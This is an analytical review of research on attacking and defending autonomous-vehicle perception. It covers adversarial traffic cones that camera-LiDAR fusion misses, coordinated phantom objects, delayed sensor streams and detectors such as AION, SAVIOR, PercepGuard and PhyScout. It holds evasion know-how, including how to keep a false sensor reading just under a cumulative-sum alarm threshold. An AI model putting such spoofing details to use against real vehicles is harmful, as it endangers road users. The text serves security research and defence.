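In a simulator, Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs at 30 km/h and stopped for the ordinary cone in all 100. Both networks missed the altered cone in every frame. The researchers tested neither a complete vehicle on a real road nor fusion by a trained neural network. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes the objects as evading all the fusion-based detectors tested, but those detectors all used fixed rules for fusion.

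Changes to the recognition software helped only partly. Smoothing the input data cut the attack's success rate for the cone to 66% without reducing detection of the ordinary cone, and retraining a camera network on altered objects cut the rate for the bench to 69%. Cao and colleagues warn that attackers can adapt to input smoothing. In a conference poster, Cao, Wang and colleagues report that they had informed 31 companies by January 2022, and that 18 had replied and begun to investigate.

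### Two false signals in the same place

In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) studied the opposite error, in which the camera and LiDAR data both contain an object that does not exist. They inserted cars and pedestrians from KITTI recordings into 400 other scenes, 20 to 40 metres ahead of the vehicle. Each insertion was an image patch and a cluster of LiDAR points aligned to project onto it.

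They counted a detection if the software reported the right class in the intended place with a confidence score above 0.5.

| Result | Cars | Pedestrians | Both classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Objects detected | 176 (88%) | 166 (83%) | 342 (85.5%) |
| Mean score when detected | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Median score when detected | 0.79 | 0.56 | not given |

Khan and Hasan call the scores alarmingly high, which is fair for the cars, but half of the detected pedestrians scored 0.56 or less, just above the threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would have removed more than half of the pedestrian detections, but also some real pedestrians.

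Khan and Hasan propose a physical attack with two coordinated signals, but they did not build it. They simulated its intended result by digitally inserting false data into the camera and LiDAR streams. The 85.5% figure is therefore the chance that the software accepts the false data once it is in both streams. It does not account for whether anyone could put the data there from the roadside.

Khan, Islam and Hasan's 2026 survey of attacks includes a one-scene version of the experiment and lists several physical obstacles. Light weakens with distance, camera filters block part of it, and too much of it saturates the image. The LiDAR signal also needs precise timing. The digital test is closer to compromising a computer that relays both streams.

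### What the camera contributed

It is unclear how much the image patches mattered. The detector was built on PointPillars, a neural network that normally takes only a point cloud. Khan and Hasan describe a pipeline that would use both sensors by attaching image information to each LiDAR point before PointPillars processes it, but they do not identify the image network or explain how they adapted the pre-trained detector to the extra information. The survey classes PointPillars as LiDAR-only in its background section but calls it a fusion model when describing the one-scene test.

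A control experiment would settle the matter by changing one source at a time. Khan and Hasan report only one of the four useful runs:

| Image | Point cloud | Detections in 400 scenes | What a high rate would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Object added | Not reported | False LiDAR points are enough |
| Object added | Unchanged | Not reported | A false image is enough |
| Object added | Object added in the same place | 342 | The software accepts matching false data |
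| Object added | Object added in a different place | Not reported | The software does not require a match |

If the first run also produced about 340 detections, the camera would have contributed almost nothing. This is plausible because Hallyburton and colleagues found that common fusion software depends mostly on LiDAR. One of Khan and Hasan's own illustrations shows an unmodified camera view, and they attribute the false detection to the added LiDAR points.

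The experiment would have been more informative if it had used one of the three camera-LiDAR systems from the frustum study, which generally accepted less than 5% of false LiDAR objects that had no counterpart in the image. If matching image patches had raised that rate to 85%, the increase would have been strong evidence that false agreement defeats fusion.

Khan and Hasan also did not test a consistency check. The patches and points are designed to line up, so a simple projection test would probably accept them if a separate camera detector recognized the patches. Khan and Hasan do not report how often a detector recognized them. If it recognized only half, the other half would appear as LiDAR objects with no matching camera detection, a conflict that a check can flag.

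Khan and Hasan call their results the first quantitative evidence that malicious agreement between sensors can compromise fusion. Cao and colleagues had measured joint failures five years earlier, so the claim can hold at most for invented objects. Even for those, Khan and Hasan did not run a LiDAR-only test, so the 342 detections are mainly evidence that a detector built on a LiDAR network accepts realistic false points.

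### What could still expose the error

The altered cone disappears from the list of recognized objects but remains in the raw LiDAR data. A cone 1 metre tall spans about 8 degrees at 7 metres, so a LiDAR with 0.4 degrees between its beams would place about 20 rows of points on it. Software could treat any solid cluster in the lane as an obstacle, even if it doesn't recognize the object. This is an inference from the geometry, and Cao and colleagues did not test it. Such a rule would also react to spray, leaves and harmless debris, so it might suit gentle slowing better than emergency braking.

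A solid object casts a shadow in LiDAR data because it blocks the laser pulses that would otherwise reach the road behind it. Khan and Hasan added false points but kept all the original ones, so their data can contain points that are physically incompatible. Suppose the LiDAR is 1.7 metres above a flat road. A pulse that passes 0.7 metres above the road at a distance of 20 metres reaches the surface at 34 metres. If the data contain that road point, the pulse cannot have struck a pedestrian's leg at 20 metres.

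CARLO checks for this kind of contradiction, and a phantom on an open road has no real car in front of it to hide it. A shadow test might therefore catch many of the inserted objects, though nobody has reported trying this. The test could do worse against a physical attack, because a false signal may replace the original measurement instead of adding to it.

Khan and Hasan tested single frames, so their results don't show whether a tracker would accept the phantom. As the vehicle approaches, a false pedestrian has to stay in one place on the road and grow in the image at the right rate. With the 720-pixel focal length used earlier, a person 1.7 metres tall should grow from about 31 pixels at 40 metres to 61 pixels at 20 metres. Two separately controlled signals might stop matching over those 20 metres, but an intruder who can edit both data streams could calculate the correct growth.

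Checking for persistence across frames helps little with the altered cone. Both networks missed it in every frame of the simulated approach, so the tracker had no detection to follow.

A second camera may expose a false image by measuring how far away it is. In Khan and Hasan's scenario, the image could lie on the road surface. If the camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road and the LiDAR places the false pedestrian at 20 metres, the line of sight through the pedestrian's waist, 1 metre above the ground, meets the road 60 metres away. The image of the waist would have to lie there. Stereo cameras half a metre apart would measure a disparity of 6 pixels for it, compared with 18 for a real pedestrian at 20 metres. The head would be harder to fake, because it is higher than the camera and its line of sight never meets the road.

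This calculation does not apply to false data written directly into both cameras' streams or to an image on a wall at the matching distance. Khan and Hasan used one camera view and did not test the comparison.

For hidden objects, Cao and colleagues suggest combining cameras or LiDARs mounted in different positions, but they did not test that either. Their results give some reason for caution, because the altered cone escaped detection more than 95% of the time on average at distances from 5 to 35 metres, and the cube remained hidden when the test car recorded it from the front and the left. However, the cone test varied the sideways position by only 10 centimetres either way, and the cube test used only LiDAR. The view from another vehicle much farther to the side could still differ enough to reveal the object.

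Adding a third modality such as radar doesn't guarantee independent errors, even when its physics is different. Cao and colleagues thought radar might make their attack harder but not impossible, since an object's shape also affects radar. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, by Zhu, Miao and colleagues, later reported a test on a real-world vehicle testbed in which two small objects of a single type continuously hid a target vehicle from a system that combined LiDAR, camera and radar.

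Radar might be better at exposing a phantom car, because an empty patch of road should not reflect like a car. A missing radar detection would be weaker evidence that a pedestrian is a phantom, because pedestrians reflect radar less strongly. Khan and Hasan did not include radar in their experiment.

Thermal cameras offer another comparison. *Seeing is Deceiving*, a 2025 study of false LiDAR objects produced by mirrors, proposed that a thermal camera would see only background temperature where the LiDAR reported an object. The study also describes a test vehicle fitted with a thermal camera, and software developed to find anomalous regions in the thermal images. This is a practical step towards a check, but the study dealt with false LiDAR objects, not matching false data in an ordinary camera and a LiDAR. A thermal check would also be less useful for objects such as traffic cones, which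 may be close to the background temperature.

The same study proposed a monitor to flag conflicts between LiDAR and other sensors, but warned that a simple version could discard real obstacles that the camera misses in poor light.

### Are consistency defences really absent?

Some defences already account for consistency between sensors. The abstract of the survey by Khan, Islam and Hasan lists the absence of such defences as a research gap, which is wrong if taken literally. Liu and Park published LIFE in 2021, and Hallyburton and colleagues tested their data-asymmetry monitor and track-to-track fusion in 2023. The frustum study, one of the survey's 48 papers, discusses LIFE. The survey also counts 16 multi-sensor defences, but these are weaker counterexamples because a proposal to add fusion does not necessarily include a consistency check.

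The survey's method helps explain the omission. Its search string combined terms for automated vehicles with terms for attacks, such as "sensor spoofing", but included no terms for defences or consistency checks. To be included, a paper also had to demonstrate that an attack was feasible. These criteria suit a survey of attacks, but the absence of a type of defence from the survey does not prove that none exists.

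*Safety in Embodied AI* lists MMCert (2024), a certified defence for models that take several kinds of input. Such a defence guarantees a model's behaviour for input changes up to a stated size. It does not test whether the inputs agree, and a large coordinated change could fall outside the guarantee.

The tests of LIFE altered one sensor's data at a time, and the two remedies from 2023 depend on the assumption that only one sensor is compromised. The results therefore do not show how these checks would perform if both sensors supplied matching false evidence.

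## Delayed sensor streams: DejaVu and AION

Camera and LiDAR data can both be genuine and still mislead a vehicle if they come from different moments. An attacker can cause this by delaying one sensor's data or changing its timestamps, without altering any pixels or laser points. Most of the checks described so far compare where objects are and assume that both sensors recorded the scene at the same time.

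### How a vehicle matches data in time

Suppose another car is closing at 20 metres per second and the LiDAR data are 0.1 seconds old, a delay of one frame for a LiDAR that scans ten times a second. The LiDAR then places the car 20 × 0.1 = 2 metres farther away than it is.

Cameras and LiDARs rarely record at the same instant, so each sensor's computer attaches a time stamp to every message. A standard tool in ROS 2, a widely used middleware for robots and automated vehicles, pairs each camera image with the LiDAR message closest in time if the gap between their stamps is within a set tolerance. If both sensors record ten times a second, the closest message is at most 0.05 seconds away, or 1 metre at this closing speed.

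Time stamps are comparable only if the clocks agree. Many in-vehicle networks use the Precision Time Protocol, in which devices exchange timing messages to adjust their clocks to a master clock. The protocol can keep the clocks within a microsecond of each other, and the approaching car moves only 0.02 millimetres in that time.

The pairing tool uses only the time stamps, not the images or point clouds. If a message contains an old point cloud with a new time stamp, the tool pairs it with the current image.

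A geometric check may accept the pair too. In the example, a car 20 metres away appears in the LiDAR data at 22 metres, along nearly the same line of sight. By the 1/k² rule, the overlap ratio is 0.83, well above a threshold of one half. Delayed data on crossing traffic is only slightly easier to detect. With a 720-pixel focal length, a car 4.5 metres long that crosses at 10 metres per second, 20 metres away, moves 36 pixels in 0.1 seconds. Its image is 162 pixels wide, so the ratio is 0.64, still above the threshold.

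### What the DejaVu experiments measured

Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues call this kind of manipulation DejaVu in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*. They delayed recorded data by one to five frames and ran two object detectors on it, MVXNet on KITTI and BEVFusion on nuScenes. The table gives average precision for cars, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses real objects or reports false ones.

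| Delay | MVXNet, KITTI | BEVFusion, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 88.8 |
| Camera one frame late | 84.1 | 82.2 |
| LiDAR one frame late | 9.7 | 30.5 |
| Both one frame late | 9.7 | 9.6 |

For MVXNet, a one-frame LiDAR delay cut the score by 88.5%. Delaying the camera as well made no difference, so the loss came from the age of the LiDAR data and not from its conflict with the image.

Strict scoring probably accounts for part of the fall. If a detector reports a 4.5-metre car 2 metres out of place along its length, the overlap ratio is only 2.5 / 6.5, or 38%, which counts as a miss when the threshold is 50%. An error of that size matters when a car is about to brake, but the result does not mean that MVXNet stopped detecting nine cars out of ten.

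BEVFusion's score stayed at about 30.5 whether the LiDAR was one frame late or five, which is odd because a moving car should be much farther out of place after five. Shahriar and colleagues report this plateau but do not explain it.

They also tested MMF-JDT, which detects and tracks objects, on KITTI. Its tracking accuracy score, which falls with missed cars, false detections and mix-ups between cars, dropped 73%, from 82.1 to 22.1, when the camera was three frames late. Mix-ups rose from 10 to 78. A three-frame LiDAR delay lowered the score only to 81.3.

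When both streams were five frames late, the tracking score was still 80.9, but it fell to 32.4 when each stream had its own random delay of up to five frames. A tracker five frames (half a second) behind would misplace a car closing at 20 metres per second by 10 metres, so this score apparently doesn't penalize lateness. It mainly measures the harm from a mismatch between the streams, whereas the detection scores also include the harm from old data.

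The hardware test checked whether false time stamps could make the pairing tool mismatch sensor data on a real automotive network. Three small computers acted as the camera, the LiDAR and the fusion unit, and exchanged KITTI data at one frame per second. When the LiDAR's time stamps jumped by five seconds, the tool paired images with point clouds from the wrong moments. This supports the basic mechanism, but five seconds is far longer than the delays in the detector tests, and the hardware test did not measure detection.

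In a simulator test, Shahriar and colleagues fed old LiDAR data with current time stamps to the Autoware driving system. In one case the simulated car failed to detect an oncoming vehicle and hit it head-on. In another it braked hard for a vehicle that had already passed. The old data also disturbed the car's position estimate, and the car ran into a kerb.

These are individual examples, and the researchers report no success rate. The only camera they list on the simulated car is for traffic lights, so the crashes are better evidence that old LiDAR data is dangerous than that a camera-LiDAR comparison failed. The researchers did not test a physical vehicle, and they acknowledge that an attacker would need access to the car's internal network and detailed knowledge of it.

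### Different fusion software, different damage

In *Sensor Fusion Desynchronization Attacks*, an independent group, Finkenzeller, Roberts and colleagues, found similar weaknesses in other software. They tested four detectors on four KITTI driving scenes, with delays in steps of 0.2 seconds. The table gives the share of real objects detected, averaged over the four scenes.

| Detector | Type of fusion | No delay | Camera 0.2 s late | LiDAR 0.2 s late |
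|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOCs | Late | 92% | 9% | 8% |
| Frustum ConvNet | In successive stages | 76% | 11% | 12% |
| EPNet | Feature-level | 94% | 87% | 10% |
| VirConv-L | Early | 90% | 86% | 82% |

Finkenzeller and colleagues conclude that LiDAR delays do more harm than camera delays, but at 0.2 seconds this difference comes almost entirely from EPNet. They also suggest that early fusion is more robust because the model can use all the raw data, but they base this on one early-fusion model. Shahriar and colleagues also class MVXNet as early fusion, and its score fell by nearly nine-tenths after a shorter LiDAR delay. The type of fusion alone therefore doesn't predict how well a detector will tolerate delays.

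Longer delays sometimes reduced detection less than shorter ones. In the highway scene, EPNet detected 55% of objects when the camera was 0.4 seconds late and 79% when it was 1.6 seconds late. Finkenzeller and colleagues attribute such recoveries to a second car moving into the place where the first had been. The same coincidence could defeat a consistency check, since in steady traffic the camera and LiDAR may show a car in the same position while recording two different cars.

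Finkenzeller and colleagues review earlier tests in which delays of no more than 20 milliseconds between a camera and inertial sensors degraded a machine's estimate of its path. They also describe a method that compensates for lag by using past LiDAR frames to predict the current scene. Most of this earlier work treats delay as accidental and does not try to detect deliberate delays.

### How AION detects a delay

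*Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2026) proposes AION, a detector that ignores the time stamps and tests whether the contents of the two streams fit the same moment.

1. A neural network converts the features of each camera image and each point cloud into a list of 256 numbers. Training makes the two lists similar if they come from the same moment and dissimilar if they don't.
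2. AION keeps a short window of recent frames, normally three from each sensor. It computes the cosine similarity between every camera list and every LiDAR list, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The result is a 3 × 3 grid, with the highest values on the diagonal if the streams are in step.
3. It applies dynamic time warping, a method for aligning two sequences that may run at different speeds or with a lag. The method considers paths through the grid from the oldest pair to the newest, moving forward one frame in either sequence or in both at each step. AION picks the path with the highest total similarity.
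4. It turns that total into a misalignment score, which rises as the total falls.

Neighbouring frames look alike, so the training in step 1 penalises similarity less when frames are close together. If two lists from different moments are too similar, it weights the penalty by tanh(g/τ), where g is the gap in frames and τ sets how quickly the weight grows. *On the Fragility of Multimodal Perception to Temporal Misalignment in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of AION, uses τ = 3, which gives a weight of 0.32 for a gap of one frame, 0.76 for three and almost 1 for ten.

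The same account defines the score as the window length minus the total similarity along the path. In a simplified example with a three-frame window, matching frames have a similarity of 1 and all others 0. If the streams are in step, the path runs down the diagonal and its total similarity is 3, so the score is 0. If the LiDAR is one frame late, the first camera frame matches the second LiDAR frame and the second camera frame matches the third. The best path then has a total similarity of 2, so the score is 1.

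The calculation takes about 3.3 milliseconds on a graphics card several years old, or about 3% of the time between frames at ten frames per second.

### How reliable are its alarms?

Shahriar and colleagues report AION's results mainly as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the alarm threshold changes. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen manipulated window scores higher than a randomly chosen unmanipulated one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

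They tested seven patterns of delay on KITTI and nuScenes, including frozen frames, irregular delays, gradual drift and frames in reverse order. AION's average AUROC was 0.95 whether they delayed only the camera or only the LiDAR. They report 0.92 for delays to both streams, but that average leaves out two of the seven patterns. With all seven included, it falls to about 0.75.

Despite an AUROC of 0.95, AION detects fewer than half of the delayed windows on average when its threshold is strict enough to limit false alarms. With a false-positive rate below 1%, it flagged on average 44% of windows with a delayed camera and 49% with a delayed LiDAR on KITTI. On nuScenes it flagged about 36% in both cases. At ten checks a second, even a 1% false-positive rate would produce 360 false alarms an hour.

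A delay that lasts for many frames gives AION several chances to catch it, but these chances are not independent, because neighbouring windows share frames and scenery. If they were independent, a detector that flags 36% of delayed windows would catch 99% of delays lasting ten windows. The real rate would be lower, and Shahriar and colleagues do not report how often AION catches a whole episode.

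The paper describes the detection rates at this threshold as preliminary, and one of them conflicts with its main results. When both KITTI streams ran in reverse, AION reportedly flagged every manipulated window with a false positive rate under 1%. That would require an AUROC of at least 0.99, but the paper reports 0.52.

Shahriar and colleagues also ran AION on a hardware network. The score rose when they shifted the clocks, then fell again. They did not test an adaptive attacker, who might keep each delay just below the alarm threshold.

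### When both streams are equally late

AION compares the streams only with each other, so it has little to detect when both are delayed by the same amount. Such a delay can still do great harm, as the drop in BEVFusion's score from 88.8 to 9.6 shows.

The two patterns missing from the 0.92 average are of this kind. When both streams ran backwards together, each image still matched its point cloud, and AION's AUROC was 0.52 on KITTI and 0.51 on nuScenes, no better than guessing. In the other five patterns, the researchers gave the two streams different delays.

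With both streams frozen, AION's AUROC was only 0.13 on KITTI and 0.10 on nuScenes, so it usually rated frozen data as more normal than unmanipulated data. This is probably because of how it adds up similarity. If nothing changes, all nine cells of the grid contain a 1, and the best path can pass through five of them, for a total of 5 instead of 3. The score then falls to −2.

Flagging unusually low scores would not solve the problem, because a car waiting at a red light in a still scene produces the same pattern. Shahriar and colleagues suggest adding inertial measurements and other data from the vehicle's internal network, but they leave this to future work. They also did not test a steady, equal lag in two moving streams. AION would presumably not flag it, since every image would still match its point cloud.

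### What authenticated time stamps would solve

Shahriar and colleagues recommend that sensors cryptographically sign their time stamps, using a hardware clock and a sequence number that only increases. A program without the sensor's key could not put a new time stamp on an old point cloud, as happened in the simulator. Signed stamps would also expose many delays that are the same for every sensor. If the camera and LiDAR data both carry a validly signed time from half a second ago, the fusion computer can compare that time with its own clock and see that both are old.

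A valid signature does not show that the sensor's clock was right. Finkenzeller and colleagues assume that the data are authentic and unaltered, but still consider desynchronization possible because an attacker may disturb the clocks. A device using the Precision Time Protocol estimates how long timing messages take to arrive by halving the round-trip time. If genuine messages take longer in one direction, the clock is wrong by half the difference, while every signature remains valid. A clock error of 0.1 seconds would need a difference of 0.2 seconds, which is very large for a network inside a car, so a limit on the round-trip time should catch errors of that size. Finkenzeller and colleagues recommend consistency checks between sensors and PTPsec, an extension of the protocol designed to protect against such delays.

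On AION's hardware network, each computer stamped a message when it published it, not when a sensor captured the data, so data delayed before publication would still get a valid, recent time stamp. An intruder who controls the sensor's computer and its signing key can also give old data a valid, recent stamp.

A correct time stamp can't replace missing data. If the latest point cloud is half a second old, the vehicle can slow down or predict how the scene has changed, but it still lacks a current measurement.

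A vehicle could benefit from using both AION and signed time stamps because they have different weaknesses. AION can detect unequal delays even if the clocks are wrong. It could miss equal delays, which signed stamps can expose as long as the clocks are right. Both methods could fail if two sensors sent equally old data and their clocks were wrong by the same amount. Independent motion data might still reveal the delay, because the old scene would not reflect the car's latest turn or braking.

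## Perception checked against the vehicle's own motion

When a vehicle turns, brakes or speeds up, the scene its sensors record must change to match. Telemetry can therefore expose false camera or LiDAR data, even when the two agree with each other. Camera images of the passing scenery can likewise expose a false reported position or speed. In both cases, the conclusion depends on which source has not been manipulated.

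### What motion predicts about the next frame

Akowuah and Kong define a physical invariant as a property that a physical system always has because its state changes according to physical laws. For example, a car that approaches a parked lorry at 15 metres per second should get 1.5 metres closer to it every tenth of a second. If the LiDAR distance stays constant, either the lorry is driving away at the same speed or one of the measurements is wrong.

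Turning constrains the data too. A common simplified model of a car treats the two wheels on each axle as one:

β = arctan( l₂ / (l₁ + l₂) · tan δ )

turn rate = (v / l₂) · sin β

Here δ is the steering angle, v is the speed, and l₁ and l₂ are the distances from the car's centre of mass to its front and rear axles. β is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction its centre of mass moves. If both distances are 1.35 metres, a car travelling at 10 metres per second with a steering angle of 5 degrees turns at about 18.5 degrees per second. In a camera with a focal length of 720 pixels, distant scenery near the centre of the image should shift by about 23 pixels every tenth of a second.

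Checking perception against the car's own motion could expose some of the equal delays that AION misses. If the camera and LiDAR are both half a second late, their data show no turn for the first half-second after the car starts turning. By then the distant scenery should have moved about 118 pixels in the image. Frozen data are even easier to detect, because the scene can't stay still while the car is moving at 15 metres per second. On a straight road at constant speed, though, slightly old data show the same steady motion as current data, so comparing them with telemetry helps little until the car turns or changes speed.

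### SAVIOR: predicting what each sensor should report

In *SAVIOR*, Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020) built a check that predicts sensor readings from a model of the vehicle and the commands sent to its motors. They tested it on a drone and a small self-driving car.

The drone version uses satellite positions, three kinds of inertial and magnetic sensor, and the commands to the four rotors. Its model has 12 equations for position, speed, tilt and rotation. Under these equations, for example, a drone that tilts forward by 10 degrees without losing height accelerates at about 1.7 metres per second squared, if wind and drag are ignored. After three seconds it should have moved nearly 8 metres, so a satellite receiver that still reports the starting position is probably wrong.

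The equations have the same form for every four-rotor drone, but seven values differ, including the drone's mass and the thrust its rotors produce. The researchers recorded the commands and sensor readings from several flights and found the values that best fitted the recordings. This has to be done only once for each drone. In operation, SAVIOR repeats four steps:

1. It combines the inertial and magnetic readings to estimate the drone's tilt and heading.
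2. An extended Kalman filter, a version of the Kalman filter for more complex equations, predicts the next reading of each sensor.
3. SAVIOR subtracts the prediction from the actual reading to get the residual.
4. It adds up large residuals over time and raises an alarm for a sensor if its total exceeds a threshold.

The car version of SAVIOR uses the steering model above. The car uses a camera to follow a line, and SAVIOR compares the line's position in the image with the position expected from the car's speed and steering.

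In one test, false satellite positions diverted the drone, and SAVIOR raised an alarm after 0.2 seconds. In another, false camera images made the line appear half a metre out of place, and SAVIOR raised an alarm after 0.1 seconds. In both tests, software in the vehicle's own system inserted the false data, so the results show how SAVIOR responds to false readings but not how accurately an attacker could produce them from outside. Both changes were also abrupt, which makes them relatively easy to detect.

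Quinonez and colleagues compared SAVIOR with an earlier method, *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles* (2018). The earlier method uses simpler linear equations and adds up residuals within a fixed period, here 3 seconds. The linear equations produced larger errors when the drone changed course. They report that SAVIOR detected manipulation faster and with a better balance between detections and false alarms. SAVIOR used about 5% of the drone's processor time and 2% of the car's.

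### The cumulative-sum test

SAVIOR's fourth step is a cumulative-sum test, which updates a running score S at each time step:

S(k+1) = max(0, S(k) + |r(k)| − b)

Here r(k) is the residual at step k, and b is an allowance for ordinary errors. The score S starts at zero, rises when the residual is larger than b, and falls when it is smaller. An alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold.

Suppose b is 0.3 and the threshold is 3. A constant residual of 0.5 then adds 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 to the score at each step. The score reaches 3 at step 15 and exceeds the threshold at step 16, which is 1.6 seconds at ten steps per second.

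| Constant residual | Added to the score at each step | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.7 | Step 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | Step 16 |
| 0.35 | 0.05 | Step 61 |
| 0.3 | 0 | Never |

The test can detect errors too small to show in any single reading. For a residual of 0.35, the cumulative score rises until it triggers the alarm at step 61. A method that restarts every 3 seconds (30 steps) would discard the evidence before enough had accumulated.

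The allowance b must exceed the average size of the residuals produced by sensors that haven't been tampered with. Otherwise the score would keep rising until it caused a false alarm. For normally distributed errors, that average is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, so an allowance of 0.3 suits a standard deviation of up to roughly 0.35.

### Slow manipulation and how to limit it

An attacker who knows the allowance can keep the residual at 0.3 indefinitely. Quinonez and colleagues also calculated the largest false reading that avoids an alarm at each step:

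false reading = predicted reading ± (threshold + b − S)

With the values above, the attacker can start with an error of 3.3, which raises the score to exactly 3. After that, an error of 0.3 at every step keeps the score there.

Small residuals can add up to a large position error because each accepted reading shifts the next prediction, as it did with the tracker in the frustum study. Suppose a filter moves its position estimate one-fifth of the way towards each reading, and every residual is 0.3 metres. The estimate then shifts by 0.06 metres per step. At ten steps per second, it drifts 36 metres in a minute without the score rising. A real filter also updates its speed estimate and uses other sensors, so the drift could be faster or slower.

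The main way to limit the damage is to improve the model. If residuals in the absence of an attack are half as large, the designer can halve b, which halves the drift in this example to 18 metres per minute. Quinonez and colleagues tested this idea by manipulating the drone's gyroscope and satellite position readings as strongly as they calculated they could without being detected. SAVIOR kept the drone closer to its intended route than the 2018 method did. The researchers argue that an attacker could crash a drone protected by the older method without triggering an alarm.

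They also recommend judging a check by the worst damage possible without an alarm, not just by its detection rate. If a designer knows that undetected manipulation can move a drone by at most 2 metres, they can keep it more than 2 metres from buildings. This works only if the error has a limit. If the error grows with time, as in the example above, the vehicle needs regular position fixes from an independent source. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) studies one such growing error, slow drift in satellite positioning, in automated cars.

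Recovery software can reduce the harm after an alarm. Choi, Kate and colleagues (2020) tested such software on six vehicle systems, including a real drone and a rover, and report in *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles* that it prevented crashes. But if recovery starts only after an alarm, it can't help against manipulation that stays within the allowance.

### PercepGuard: does a person move like a person?

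PercepGuard uses motion to check the class that camera software assigns to an object. Man, Muller and colleagues (*That Person Moves Like A Car*, 2023) designed it for cases where a deceptive object or a false signal makes the software misclassify an object, such as by labelling a car "person".

Suppose a car travels at 25 metres per second behind another car at the same speed, and the camera software labels the car in front as a person. The image of the car in front stays the same size, so its distance is constant and it must also be moving at 25 metres per second, about twice the top speed of the fastest sprinters.

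PercepGuard checks an object's class against its track, the series of rectangles that the camera software draws around the object in successive images. The track records each rectangle's horizontal position, vertical position, height and width. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, predicts the object's class from the track alone. If the prediction differs from the class the camera software assigned, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

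An extended version adds six numbers at each step, three for the ego vehicle's velocity and three for the object's velocity relative to it. Rectangles alone can be ambiguous, because a car ahead at a steady distance and a pedestrian near a stopped ego vehicle can both stay in roughly the same place in the image. The ego vehicle's speed distinguishes the two cases.

Man and colleagues tested the basic version on BDD100K, a dataset of real driving videos, and the extended version on videos from the Carla driving simulator. The attacker tried to make the software classify a car as a person by adding a patch of up to 60 by 60 pixels to a 416-by-416-pixel image. Man and colleagues estimate that the largest patch would cover the whole rear of a car in most of the BDD100K recordings.

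| Version and data | Attacker | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles only, real videos | Unaware of the check | 99.6% to 100% | 5% |
| Rectangles only, real videos | Adaptive, largest patch | 86% | 5% |
| Rectangles and velocities, simulator | Adaptive, largest patch | 99% | 8% |

The paper's abstract reports a 99% true-positive rate against adaptive attacks and a 5% false-positive rate, but these figures come from different tests. The version that detected 99% of adaptive attacks had a false-positive rate of about 8%. Man and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the camera software, which was trained on real images and performed worse on simulated ones. Their explanation is plausible, because adding the velocities barely changed the false-positive rate. They did not test the extended version on real driving data, so its false-positive rate there is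 unknown.

In physical tests with patches on a monitor or from a projector, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks, or 96%.

Man and colleagues found that five frames were enough for a decision, which they equate to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second. But both datasets contain only five frames per second, so five frames in their tests covered most of a second. At 30 frames per second, objects move much less between frames, so the network would probably need retraining or a longer track.

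PercepGuard doesn't check for objects that the camera software misses. It may also have trouble distinguishing classes that move alike, such as cars and trucks, and the main tests only covered cars misclassified as people. The ego vehicle's speed is less informative at walking pace, because a person and a slow car can then move the same way.

The check also depends on an accurate track. *VOGUES*, a later paper by Muller, Man and colleagues, notes that researchers have successfully attacked object tracking as well as detection. It looks for an object's component parts to verify its class, while *PhySense*, by Yu, Li and colleagues, combines several kinds of reasoning to detect misclassification.

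### What a 5% false-positive rate would mean on the road

The 5% false-positive rate is per tracked object, so the number of false alarms an hour depends on how many objects the car tracks. If a car tracks 20 new objects a minute, an invented but modest figure for city traffic, it tracks 1,200 an hour. A 5% rate would then produce 60 false alarms an hour, and an 8% rate would produce 96.

The number could be higher because PercepGuard predicts the class again with each new frame, so a track it eventually classifies correctly may already have caused an alarm. Waiting for more frames would not help much, since the false-positive rate stopped improving after about five.

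Most of PercepGuard's alarms would be false even if it achieved its best detection rate and its best false-alarm rate at the same time. If an attacker manipulated one object in 10,000, PercepGuard would almost certainly flag it, but it would also flag about 500 unmanipulated objects, so only about one alarm in 500 would be genuine.

Such alarms could still justify a mild response, such as treating an object of uncertain class as the more vulnerable of the two possibilities and keeping a greater distance from it. A designer could also limit alarms to class changes that would alter the car's behaviour, which would exclude most confusion between cars and trucks.

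### PhyScout: testing reported motion against the scenery

*PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, uses the camera to test other data. It is based on the idea that a human driver would notice if the surroundings didn't match the car's reported movement. The system takes as input camera images, the car's estimated position and direction, and the list of detected objects with their distances.

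The method finds distinctive points in each image, such as corners and edges, and calculates their 3D locations by comparing earlier images taken from different positions. It then uses the car's reported motion to predict where each point should appear in the next image, and combines the differences between the predicted and observed positions into an error score.

For example, in a camera with a focal length of 720 pixels, a fixed point 20 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right appears 108 pixels right of centre. If the car drives 1 metre straight ahead, the point should move to 114 pixels. If false motion data also include a half-metre shift to the left, the predicted position is 133 pixels. The 19-pixel difference shows that the reported motion doesn't match the image.

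PhyScout applies a different rule to each kind of manipulation. The rules for sudden false positions, hidden obstacles and wrong classes raise an alarm when the vehicle's data change but the error score stays low:

| Manipulation | Change in the vehicle's data | What the images show |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden false position | Position jumps | Scenery moves normally, so the error stays low |
| Gradual false position | Reported motion has the wrong direction | Points miss their predicted places |
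| Invented obstacle | An object appears at a stated distance | Points inside its rectangle lie at another distance |
| Hidden obstacle | A detected object disappears | Its points are still where they should be |
| Wrong class | An object's label changes | Its points have not changed |

Xu and colleagues tested these rules with Apollo in the Carla simulator by altering Apollo's internal messages. PhyScout detected every kind of manipulation in the table, with an average processing delay of 55 to 75 milliseconds. Apollo took 208 milliseconds to turn false data into a driving command, so a warning could arrive before the car acted. PhyScout needs no graphics card and used about 8% of processor capacity while the simulated car was moving.

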